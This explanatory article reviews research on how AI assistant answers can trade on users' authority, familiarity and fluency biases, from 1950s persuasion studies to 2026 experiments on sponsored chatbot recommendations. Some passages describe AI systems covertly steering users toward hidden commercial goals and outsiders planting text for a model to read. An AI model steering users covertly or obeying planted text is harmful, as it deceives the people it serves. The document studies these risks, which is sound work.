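# How AI recommendations exploit users' cognitive biases: authority, familiarity and fluency in chatbot answers

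## What counts as exploiting a bias, and how it is measured

An AI assistant is a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. People ask assistants which car to buy, whether a news story is true and what to do about a sore knee. An assistant usually gives a synthesised answer, which merges several sources into one written reply, rather than the page of links a search engine returns.

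People judge claims partly by things other than the evidence, such as who makes the claim and how easily it reads. A cognitive bias is a habit of this kind that pushes judgement in a consistent direction, away from what the evidence supports. Researchers studying AI recommendations ask how far such biases explain why people accept synthesised answers, and whether sellers can use them to change what people choose.

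### One question, two formats

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, an online study, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans questions such as which of two SUVs has more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest used a tool that answered in prose.

With the search engine, the courier looks up each car's cargo space and length separately, then works out the two ratios. This is tedious, but the results page shows who published each figure, whether the publishers agree and, on a commercial search engine, which entries are advertisements. With the prose tool, the courier types the whole question and gets a verdict with the ratios already calculated, but no sign of any disagreement between sources. When assistants in 2023 gave links, they tended to put them in small footnotes, and the text did not always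 match the pages it cited.

So the reader of a synthesised answer has less information for judging it and must rely largely on the answer itself, which leaves more room for three well-studied biases. The authority effect means giving a claim more weight because its source seems expert or official. The familiarity effect means liking, believing or choosing something more because you have encountered it before. The fluency effect means judging a claim truer or better because it is easy to read or process.

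Familiarity and fluency overlap because repetition, like clear print and rhyme, makes a statement easier to process. Authority works differently. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* separates what people know about a source from how a statement feels to read. In one of its experiments, participants went by the source alone and ignored pictures that should have made the statements feel easier. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* describes the effect of repetition on judged truth as very robust, while other ways of making statements easier to process have given mixed results. This difference matters for assistants because smooth prose makes a statement easier to process without repeating it.

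Two other habits apply specifically to machines. Automation bias is following a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are objective and have no hidden motives. A single reply can trigger several of these habits at once by sounding expert, naming a known brand and reading easily, so researchers who vary the whole reply cannot tell which habit caused the effect.

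### Why the cues usually work, and when they stop working

None of this makes people foolish. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, asked when a person is justified in treating ease of processing as a sign of truth, and answered with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They considered only statements that a person has already met, and assumed that repetition makes true and false ones equally easy to process. The terms for fluency then cancel, which leaves

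p(true | fluent) = p(true).

If 90% of the statements someone has seen are true, a statement that feels easy to process has a 90% chance of being true. People follow this cue only loosely, and in one experiment they judged about 60% of repeated statements true. At that rate, they would be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If all the statements were false, people judging at the same rate would be right only 40% of the time.

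If true and false statements feel equally easy to process, fluency can't help people tell them apart. It only indicates that a statement comes from the pool of statements they encounter, which is mostly true, so whoever supplies those statements controls how reliable the cue is. People can adjust when the pool changes. Reber and Unkelbach describe training that led participants to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. But people need feedback to learn this, and someone who buys one SUV in ten years gets very little.

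Well-tailored writing is a cue that AI has made less reliable. A careful cover letter used to take effort, so an employer could read it as a sign of a serious applicant. In April 2023 the job site Freelancer.com gave some of its workers a button that wrote a tailored letter for them. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied about five million letters from before and after the launch. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool. Employers relied more on work history.

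*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses an economic model of the same market to estimate what happens once writing no longer signals ability. In the model, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures are simulated, and Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or job completion after the real launch. The mechanism still applies to biases, which become exploitable when someone can produce a cue without the quality it normally signals and stands to gain from doing so.

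Both conditions matter. A language model can meet the first by writing equally confident, readable paragraphs about the right cargo figure and the wrong one, but this doesn't show whether anyone gains.

### Error, unpaid bias and steering

Suppose an assistant praises one SUV's fuel economy and leaves out its poor crash rating. The model may have misread a table, its training text may have come largely from enthusiasts, or the manufacturer may have paid for the favorable answer. The user sees the same paragraph in each case.

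The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is an honest mistake. In the car experiment, the prose tool tended to get the 2020 Toyota 4Runner wrong. It gave the cargo space with the rear seats up when the question was about the space with the seats down, and so ranked the roomier car as the smaller one. Spatharioti and colleagues put this car in everyone's last task to see who would catch the error, from which nobody profited. Such mistakes do the most harm when readers are surer of the answer than they should be. Researchers call the difference between users' confidence in a model's answer and the model's own confidence the calibration gap.

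A model can also slant its output consistently without anyone paying for it. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models, small or old by today's standards, summarise product reviews and news interviews. About 22% of the summaries changed the sentiment of the original, and about 6% drew noticeably more on its opening than on its middle. If a review opens with praise and ends with complaints, a summary that favours the opening could make it sound more positive than it is. The study measured only the text and had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether the summaries would have changed what anyone bought.

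Steering means moving users towards an option because it serves someone other than the user. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the probability that a product is recommended or chosen when someone has intervened in how the model produces its answer, minus the probability when nobody has. The intervention may come from an advertiser who pays the platform, a platform that favours its own products, or an outsider who, without the platform's cooperation, plants text for the model to read. Qiu and Mei match these to disclosure rules, competition law and security work respectively. Their definition combines recommendation and choice, which are worth measuring separately because an assistant can recommend a product twice as often without selling more of it.

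It is very hard to tell steering from unpaid bias by reading the answers, as Qiu and Mei concede, because both work through emphasis and omission. The most reliable evidence is in what shapes the answers, such as the operator instruction (also called the system prompt), which is text that the company running an assistant gives the model and the user does not see. Experimenters avoid the problem by writing that instruction themselves.

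Some researchers define manipulation more narrowly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires that the system steer the user covertly, towards an objective hidden from them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) classifies cases by whether training rewarded the behaviour, whether the system intended it, whether it was covert, and whether it did harm. Under the first definition, an openly labelled sponsored recommendation is not manipulation, although it can still steer the user. Steering can also benefit the user, if the sponsor's product is the best one, so harm has to be measured separately.

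### What a study has to measure

A study of steering has to measure what people choose without promotion, what they choose with it, whether they notice it, and whether they end up worse off. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) shows one way to measure all four, using book-shopping experiments. Participants used either a search page or an AI assistant to pick an e-book to keep. A sponsored product is one that someone pays to have promoted, and the experiments treated a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

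Every group in these experiments saw some form of promotion, even if only a better place in the list, so no group provides a promotion-free baseline. The baseline is instead the rate expected by chance. Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, about 20% of choices should be sponsored books without promotion, whatever people's tastes.

The usual way to report the result is as a rise in percentage points, which hides how many people there were left to win over. Take an invented case. Of 100 people who ask an assistant about headphones, 20 pick a certain pair with no promotion. Of another 100, whose assistant promotes that pair, 44 pick it. The rise is 24 points. But 20 people in every 100 would have bought the headphones anyway, so the promotion had only 80 to work on:

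share moved = (44 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) = 24 ÷ 80 = 30%.

The share moved is the rise in the percentage of people choosing the promoted option, divided by the percentage who would not have chosen it anyway. If the headphones had started at 70 buyers in 100 and reached 94, the rise would still have been 24 points, but the share moved would have been 80%.

The formula comes from economics, where it is called the "persuasion rate". DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) used it in *Persuasion* to compare studies of advertising, voting and charity. In one early trial, a reminder card raised voter registration from 33% to 42%, so the share moved was 9 ÷ 67, or about 13%. Their full version also divides by the share of people the message reached. If the assistant had mentioned the headphones to only half of its 100 users, the share moved would rise from 30% to 60%. When a message's reach is unknown, DellaVigna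 and Gentzkow assume that it reached everyone, which makes their figure a lower bound.

The ratio also assumes that promotion drives nobody away. Jun and Lee (2018) show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that this must hold for the ratio to equal the quantity of real interest, the chance that promotion wins over someone who would otherwise have chosen differently. Suppose the sales pitch puts off 4 of the 20 people who would have bought the headphones without it. Then 28 of the 44 buyers are converts, and the true figure is 28 ÷ 80, or 35%, but the simple formula still gives 30%.

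Salvi and colleagues also report a "persuasion rate", but theirs is simply the share of people who chose a sponsored book. By that definition, the rate in the headphone example would be 44%.

The detection rate is the share of users who notice that they were steered, and it depends heavily on how researchers ask. Salvi and colleagues first asked whether the system had seemed biased, then asked those who said yes to name the products it had favoured. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%, and someone who had noticed nothing scored zero. The average of these scores will generally be lower than the share of people who said yes to the first question, and neither number is comparable with one from a study that used a different questionnaire.

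To measure whether people end up worse off, the researchers finally let the same participants keep their book or swap it for a dollar. (In a pilot that offered two dollars, nearly everyone took the money.) A book may seem worth keeping because an assistant has just talked it up, so the researchers repeated the offer after revealing which books were sponsored. A cleaner test is whether users choose a dominated option, one that leaves them worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome, because taste can't explain that choice. An example is the same phone from the same shop at a higher price.

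### Why ask for choices and not opinions

Surveys asking people whether they trust AI recommendations may be a poor guide to what they do, though they would be far cheaper to run. For the 2026 holiday season, *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans said they did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping, up from 49% the year before. *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots* (Bennett, 2026) reports a National Retail Federation survey in which 49% said they did plan to use it. But on Cyber Monday, traffic from AI tools to US retail sites was up 91% from the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026).

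These figures do not strictly contradict one another. The two surveys may have worded the question differently, and a smaller group of users could easily make more visits. But anyone using the Bank of America survey as a forecast would have expected traffic to fall, and as Sataua notes, the bank has no data on whether shoppers are actually using AI less. People can also distrust AI in general and still follow its next recommendation. DellaVigna and Gentzkow excluded studies that relied mainly on self-reported attitudes from their review.

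Observed choices are also misleading if people sort themselves into groups. Shoppers who consult an assistant may differ from those who don't, and companies tend to advertise where they already expect to sell. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who sees the promotion. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned both the interface each participant used and which books were sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the rest.

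Preregistration guards against a different problem, which is researchers trying several analyses and publishing only the one that worked. Researchers file their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data, so readers can see which predictions failed. At least three of Salvi and colleagues' predictions failed, including the prediction that a "Sponsored" label would make the assistant less persuasive.

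## 1951 to 2015: how authority, familiarity and fluency sway judgement

The evidence for the authority, familiarity and fluency effects began with experiments in which psychologists kept the words of a message fixed and changed one other thing, such as the name attached to it, the number of times people had seen it or the colour of the print. Some of these experiments have held up much better than others.

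### The name under the article

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on open questions of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. They wrote one version of each article for and one against, and put one of two names at the end. Some students read the submarine article under the name of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, while others read the same words under the name of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. About 94% of the class considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*.

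Five days earlier, the students had given their opinions on all four topics in what they thought was an unrelated national survey. They answered again right after reading the articles, and once more four weeks later, without advance notice. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, and each had read four articles, which gave 244 cases.

Under a trusted name, 23.0% of cases moved towards the article's position, compared with 6.6% under a distrusted name, after subtracting those that moved away. The students scored almost the same on a quiz about the facts, 84.0% and 81.5%, so the name affected what they accepted far more than what they learned. The gap in persuasion varied a lot by topic. It was 36% against zero for the submarine article, while an article on the future of cinemas was slightly more persuasive under a gossip columnist's name than under *Fortune* magazine's. Each topic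 figure comes from only about 30 readers, so the average is more reliable.

Four weeks later the gap had closed. Net change had fallen to about 12% for the trusted sources and risen to 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students forgot the arguments at the same rate whoever had made them, but gradually stopped connecting the topic with the source. A student asked about submarines might then remember some of the argument without thinking of *Pravda*. Of the students who had not shared a distrusted source's view beforehand, 55% could still name the source when asked, so forgetting the source can't be the whole explanation. Kelman and Hovland (1953) later found that reminding people of the source brought the gap back.

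This delayed gain, called the sleeper effect, proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974) repeatedly failed to find it and asked in their title whether it was time to lay the effect to rest. In a long series of experiments, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) obtained it reliably when people noted the main arguments and learned only afterwards that the source was unreliable. Hovland and Weiss had also put the source's name at the end of the article, just as footnotes come at the end of a chatbot's answer.

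Every article in the 1951 experiment had a name on it, so the results can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made readers believe an article more or *Pravda*'s made them believe it less. Hovland and Weiss thought the second effect was mainly responsible, but said that settling the question would need a neutral baseline. The missing baseline matters here because AI assistants often give answers with no author's name.

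### When people go by the source

Hovland and Weiss left it to later research to explain why the name mattered so much for submarines and not for cinemas. The best-known general explanation is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking through the arguments. People do this when they care about the outcome and are able to judge the case, and whether they are persuaded then depends on how strong the arguments are. Otherwise they rely on cues that take less work, such as the speaker's expertise.

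Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested the model in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They played 145 students a recording arguing that everyone should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students heard that the rule might start the following year, in time to affect them, and others that it was ten years away. The arguments were either strong or weak, and supposedly came from either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source.

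Someone asking an AI assistant for advice may lack the motivation or the ability to evaluate the answer. A person buying a phone charger may not care enough to check the reasoning, while a person with a sore knee may care a great deal but be unable to judge a claim about cartilage. The persuasion model predicts that both will rely on how expert the answer seems.

Not all replications have supported the model. It predicts that people who enjoy thinking hard will respond more to the strength of an argument, but *Many Labs 3* (2016), a large project across some 20 university samples, found no sign of this. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) replied that the project had shortened the message and weakened the contrast between the arguments. When they restored features of the original procedure, the effect appeared. The prediction can hold, but it seems to need quite favourable conditions, which ordinary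 reading on a phone may not provide.

### Sounding sure

Listeners often can't see expertise directly, so they look for signs of it. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to compare two imaginary financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise, one giving more extreme probabilities than the other. Suppose, for illustration, that each adviser is right about 14 stocks out of 20. One says "70% sure" each time, which matches the record, while the other says "95% sure" and is badly overconfident.

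People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more. Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic. It is reasonable as long as people who know more are also more confident, which is often the case, and speakers face some consequence for confident mistakes.

A confident mistake can damage a speaker's credibility if the listener finds out. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) had people read the testimony of two witnesses. One was sure of everything and the other admitted doubt about a detail. At first, readers found the fully confident witness more credible. After learning that both had got that detail wrong, readers trusted the doubtful witness more. But this correction depends on the listener discovering the error, and a buyer who never tries the rival product won't discover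 that the recommendation was wrong.

### Liking what is familiar, and buying it

Seeing something repeatedly can make people like it more, even if nobody argues for it or recommends it. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed invented words to students up to 25 times each, telling them the words were Turkish adjectives. He then asked them to guess how good or bad a thing each word meant. The more often they had seen a word, the better the meaning they guessed. He got similar results with Chinese-style characters and with yearbook photographs of strangers, whom students expected to like more after seeing them more often. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect.

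Bornstein (1989) pooled 208 experiments on how exposure affects liking and found a modest but dependable average correlation of 0.26. In a later review, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) found that liking rose over the early exposures and then declined.

Liking a made-up word has no consequences, so the shopping experiments are a harder test of familiarity. In *Effects of Brand Awareness on Choice for a Common, Repeat-Purchase Product*, Hoyer and Brown (1990) had students choose among three brands of peanut butter over several rounds and let them taste each one. Some students were offered one well-known brand and two unknown ones, while others were offered only unknown brands. The students offered a known brand mostly chose it. They also sampled fewer brands and, when quality differed, ended up with the best peanut butter significantly less often than the other students. Macdonald and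 Sharp (2000) repeated the study with fruit cordial and again found a strong preference for the known brand, despite differences in quality and price.

In these experiments, relying on familiarity led students to make worse choices, even though they could have discovered by tasting that the known brand was inferior. Recognising a brand seems to have made further tasting feel unnecessary early on. People who ask an AI assistant for a recommendation usually can't try the options before choosing.

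Choosing the familiar can also be sensible, as Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) argue in *Models of Ecological Rationality*. They describe the recognition heuristic, in which people who recognise only one of two things infer that it ranks higher on whatever they are judging. When they asked students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants, about two-thirds of the Americans answered correctly. All of the Germans did, because most had heard only of San Diego, which was then the larger city.

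How well the rule works depends on what Goldstein and Gigerenzer call recognition validity. Take all the pairs in which a person recognises one thing and not the other. If the recognised one really ranks higher in R pairs and lower in W pairs, then

recognition validity = R ÷ (R + W).

If the headphones from the brand the shopper knows are better in 70 of 100 such pairs, the validity is 70%, and following recognition beats guessing. If heavy advertising then makes some poor brands just as famous, the validity might drop to 50%, no better than a coin toss. The shopper would feel no difference, because the names would be as familiar as before.

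People don't always judge by recognition, however. Oppenheimer (2003), in *Not So Fast! (And Not So Frugal!)*, asked Stanford students to compare the sizes of small towns near the campus and invented foreign cities. The students often judged the invented city to be larger, although they recognised only the town. They knew the town because they lived nearby, so recognising it was no evidence of its size. A shopper who remembers learning a brand's name from a television advertisement could discount the name's familiarity in the same way, but people often remember a name and forget where they came across it.

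### From repetition to belief

Repetition can also make a statement seem true. In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had college students judge the truth of 60 statements and say how sure they felt about each. The statements covered subjects such as politics, sport and the arts, and sounded plausible, but most students were unlikely to know them. One false example, which *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023) quotes, was "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies." The students came back twice, at two-week intervals, and each time rated 60 statements, including some from the earlier lists.

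Ratings of the repeated statements, both true and false, rose from session to session, while ratings of the others did not change. Nobody had offered any argument or evidence between sessions. This result is now called the illusory truth effect.

The illusory truth effect is easy to mistake for mere exposure. If repetition makes people like a statement more, or find it more important, they might rate it higher on any scale. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) point out in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* that most experiments on repeated statements measure only perceived truth, so they can't separate the two effects.

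The standard explanation is ease of processing. The first time someone reads the claim about divorce, they have to work out what it means and how divorce might relate to technology. That work leaves a trace in memory, which makes the claim easier to process when they read it again two weeks later. The reader notices the ease but not its cause. Because ease and truth usually go together in everyday life, the reader takes the ease as a sign that the claim is right.

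Researchers have tested parts of this chain separately. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) confirmed that people read repeated questions faster. The study used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for one answer. When the model covered only the time people took to answer, repetition did not speed up the build-up of evidence, but it did tilt people towards "true" from the start. When the model included reading time, repetition also sped up the build-up. Repeated statements therefore seem to gain some of their advantage while people are still reading them.

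In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) ran a tougher test by making statements easier to read without repeating them. They printed statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background in colours that were easy or hard to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often. Since all the statements were new, familiarity could not explain the difference. The experiment is the main reason to think that fluency links repetition to belief, and to suspect that clear writing could produce belief on its own.

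But print contrast has influenced truth judgements much less reliably than repetition has. One possible reason is that people notice ease mainly when it surprises them. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) describes this idea as the discrepancy-attribution hypothesis, in which a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several hard ones. If that is right, prose that is easy to read throughout may gain less credibility than a single clear sentence on a page that is otherwise hard to read.

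A well-known experiment found that people solved trick maths problems more often when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the effort made them think. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it and found no effect. So even if people believe text more readily when it is easy to read, we can't assume that making it harder to read would make them more careful.

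Referential theory is an alternative to the fluency account, though the two are compatible. It holds that people judge a statement by the ideas it brings to mind and how well those ideas fit together. For example, reading a claim about divorce and advanced societies links the two in memory, and a second reading strengthens the link, so the claim later seems to fit what the reader knows. Both accounts predict that repeating a claim should make it more believable even when the wording changes, as long as the meaning stays the same. This matters for assistants because they seldom phrase a claim the same way twice.

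Some researchers doubt that believing repeated statements is a mistake at all. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which it makes beliefs more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes slips. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a source gets such things right 80% of the time, with each report a fresh attempt. After one report, the chance that the claim is true is 80%. After two matching reports, it is

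(0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 94%.

If the second report copies the first, though, it adds no information and the chance stays at 80%. Hasher's students were seeing copies, as people do when an advertisement runs again. An assistant that merges five web pages into one reply can leave the reader unable to tell whether the pages checked the claim independently or took it from the same press release.

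### How large the effect is

*The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010), the first meta-analysis of the illusory truth effect, combined 51 studies. The effect was 0.39 standard deviations when researchers compared ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, updated this with 182 studies and 31,184 participants, and estimated an effect size of 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement picked at random would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect on any one judgement is small, but it could still matter to a seller who can repeat a claim to millions of people.

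The figure of 0.37 is already corrected for the suspiciously large effects reported in small studies. An earlier review found that 96% of studies of the effect reported statistically significant results, far more than expected if researchers also published their failures. Most of the studies were also not preregistered. Ye and colleagues rated only 43 of the 182 as having a low risk of bias, although the results of those 43 did not differ significantly from the rest. The effect of repetition on belief has the firmest support of the findings in this section.

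What people do when they first meet a statement makes a large difference, as Ye and colleagues found when they grouped the results:

| At the first reading, participants... | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| only read or heard the statement | 0.47 |
| did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 |
| judged whether it was true | 0.10 |
| got a sign that it was false | −0.18 |

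The negative figure means that people believed the repeated statements less than new ones. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, but the advantage of judging truth at the outset remained when Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences. Some experiments suggest that this advantage wears off after about two days. Most people reading an assistant's reply are probably closer to the top of the table than to the third row, because they asked a question to get an answer rather than to judge whether one is true.

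The effect was also smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia (0.41), possibly because readers are warier of headlines. As both theories predict, rewording a statement without changing its meaning did not significantly weaken the effect, though only 16 of the 366 results come from reworded statements.

### Noticing where the ease comes from

If people mistake ease for truth, pointing out its source should help. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) showed this with rhyme in *Birds of a Feather Conjoin Flawlessly (?)*. Participants judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" to be a more accurate account of human behaviour than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The rhyme's advantage shrank when the researchers told people to separate what a saying claimed from how poetically it was put. Oppenheimer's students, who knew why a nearby town was familiar, made a similar correction without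 prompting.

General warnings look less useful. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between studies that warned participants some statements might be false and studies that did not, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final judgement. Individual experiments have found that an early warning helps, but Ye and colleagues suggest that it may add little when people are already judging truth. By contrast, telling participants which statements were false reversed the effect, especially when the correction came at the end of the first session. Bare labels, such as a note that fact-checkers disputed a claim, made no reliable difference, but this finding rests on five results.

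### Does knowing the answer help?

Fazio and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repeating a statement raised people's belief in it, even when it was false and contradicted something they knew. They mixed statements about well-known facts with statements about obscure ones, and repetition raised belief in both. For decades, psychologists had assumed that repetition works only on people who don't know the answer, so hearing repeatedly that the Atlantic is the largest ocean should not convince anyone who has learned that it is the Pacific.

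To explain the result, they compared two orders in which a reader might settle on an answer. In the fluency-first version, a statement that feels easy gets a "true" straight away, and the reader searches memory only if it doesn't. In the knowledge-first version, the reader searches memory first and uses ease only if the search fails. Let K be the chance of finding the relevant fact in memory, F the chance that ease decides the matter and G the chance that a pure guess is "true". For a false statement, the chance of a wrong "true" is

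fluency first: F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G

knowledge first: (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G].

Suppose a reader almost certainly knows the fact (K = 0.9), G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. If fluency comes first, wrong answers rise from 14.5% to 33.5%. If knowledge comes first, they rise only from 5.5% to 6.5%. For a reader who knows nothing about the subject (K = 0), they rise from 55% to 65% in both versions. Repetition therefore adds more errors for the well-informed reader than for the uninformed one if fluency comes first. The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first version better.

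*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that conclusion. It found that the knowledge-first model used by Fazio and colleagues had too many unknowns for the data to determine. The model also assumed that people retrieve the relevant fact as easily when a statement is false as when it is true, but reading "helicopters have no engine" is unlikely to remind someone that helicopters have one. After both problems were fixed, the two competing models fitted seven existing datasets about equally well.

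The same paper then reports an experiment designed to tell the knowledge-first and fluency-first models apart, with 198 people and some false statements that were plainly absurd. Repetition raised belief by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible false ones and 0.17 even for absurd ones, which almost everyone could reject. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well and the fluency-first model fitted them badly.

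In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each judgement. For example, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't before judging the false statement that a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine. Students were far more accurate after useful hints than after irrelevant ones, and the knowledge-first model again did better, though it fitted the data less well than in the first experiment. But the hints did not shrink the effect of repetition, which is some evidence against the idea that available knowledge stops fluency from affecting judgement. Knowledge does seem to protect people more than the 2015 paper suggested, but most clearly when a claim is absurd, and claims about products are usually plausible.

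## 1990s to 2021: advice from machines and ranked search results

By the time chatbots arrived, people had spent decades taking advice from machines such as cockpit alarms, statistical forecasts and search engines. They often followed the advice without checking it, but they could also lose trust in a machine after seeing it make a mistake. They brought both habits to AI assistants.

### Following the cockpit computer

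In the 1990s, aircraft computers were taking over much of the work of watching instruments. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested how this affected pilots in simulated flights. They looked for omission errors, in which a pilot fails to deal with a problem because the computer did not point it out, and commission errors, in which a pilot follows a wrong instruction from the computer without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one case the computer falsely reported an engine fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

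People also miss things without a computer's help, so a fair test needs an unaided group. Skitka made this comparison with 80 students in *Automation*, a report for NASA. The students had to keep a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when to press a button. These students knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

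Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

The aid still did more good than harm, because it was usually right. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, reported that people without the aid did better, but in the NASA report this is true only of the events that the aid got wrong. Skitka's averages work out to these rates of correct responses:

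| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 94% | 82% |
| 12 that the aid got wrong | 47% | 99% |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

If people kept behaving this way whatever the aid's reliability, it would stop being useful once it got about one event in five wrong.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it was about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid had relieved them of responsibility, so people can rely on a machine that they don't especially trust.

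In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second crew member or putting the word "Verify" next to every instruction made no difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that people relax their monitoring mainly when several tasks compete for their attention, as they did for these students.

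Someone reading a chatbot's answer at home has more attention to spare than someone operating a machine, but checking the answer takes more effort than glancing at a gauge. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. If an assistant recommends an SUV without mentioning its poor crash rating, nothing in the answer prompts the buyer to check the rating.

### Why software seems to have no motives

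The pilots and students had a practical reason to rely on the computer, since it was usually right. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, proposed that people also give machines credit simply for being machines. In an early experiment, he and Clifford Nass showed people identical online news stories and varied who had supposedly selected them. People rated the stories as better when they thought the computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. Sundar later attributed such results to the machine heuristic, in which people presume, for example, that a computer lacks the political views an editor might have.

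Sundar and Jinyoung Kim tested the idea with something riskier than news in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They had 160 people book a flight through a chat agent, either human or machine, which then asked for their credit card number. People were more willing to give it to the machine. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the difference appeared only among people who already believed machines are safer and more trustworthy. The study measured only what people said they would do.

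The weak point in this reasoning is that the company running a program has motives even if the program doesn't. Sundar himself warned that the people behind a machine could exploit users' trust in it. *Influence of human versus AI recommenders* notes that although companies design and control AI recommenders, consumers typically don't see them as trying to sell something, whereas they do see advertisements that way. That description draws on earlier research, not the paper's own experiments. If it is right, people would be less suspicious of a paid recommendation from a machine than of the same words from a salesperson.

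*Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024) studied software that decides which posts to remove from social media. People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about the software, while others assumed that machines can't make subtle judgements.

### Do people avoid algorithms or prefer them?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people often refuse to let a good statistical model make forecasts for them. In the first of five studies, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done, using details from their real applications. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same details. Before any money was at stake, some participants saw 15 of the model's predictions, each followed by the true result. Others saw only their own predictions and the results, both sets,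 or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, though betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. The pattern held when the choice was between the model and another person, and when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, a task in which humans made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they still chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform.

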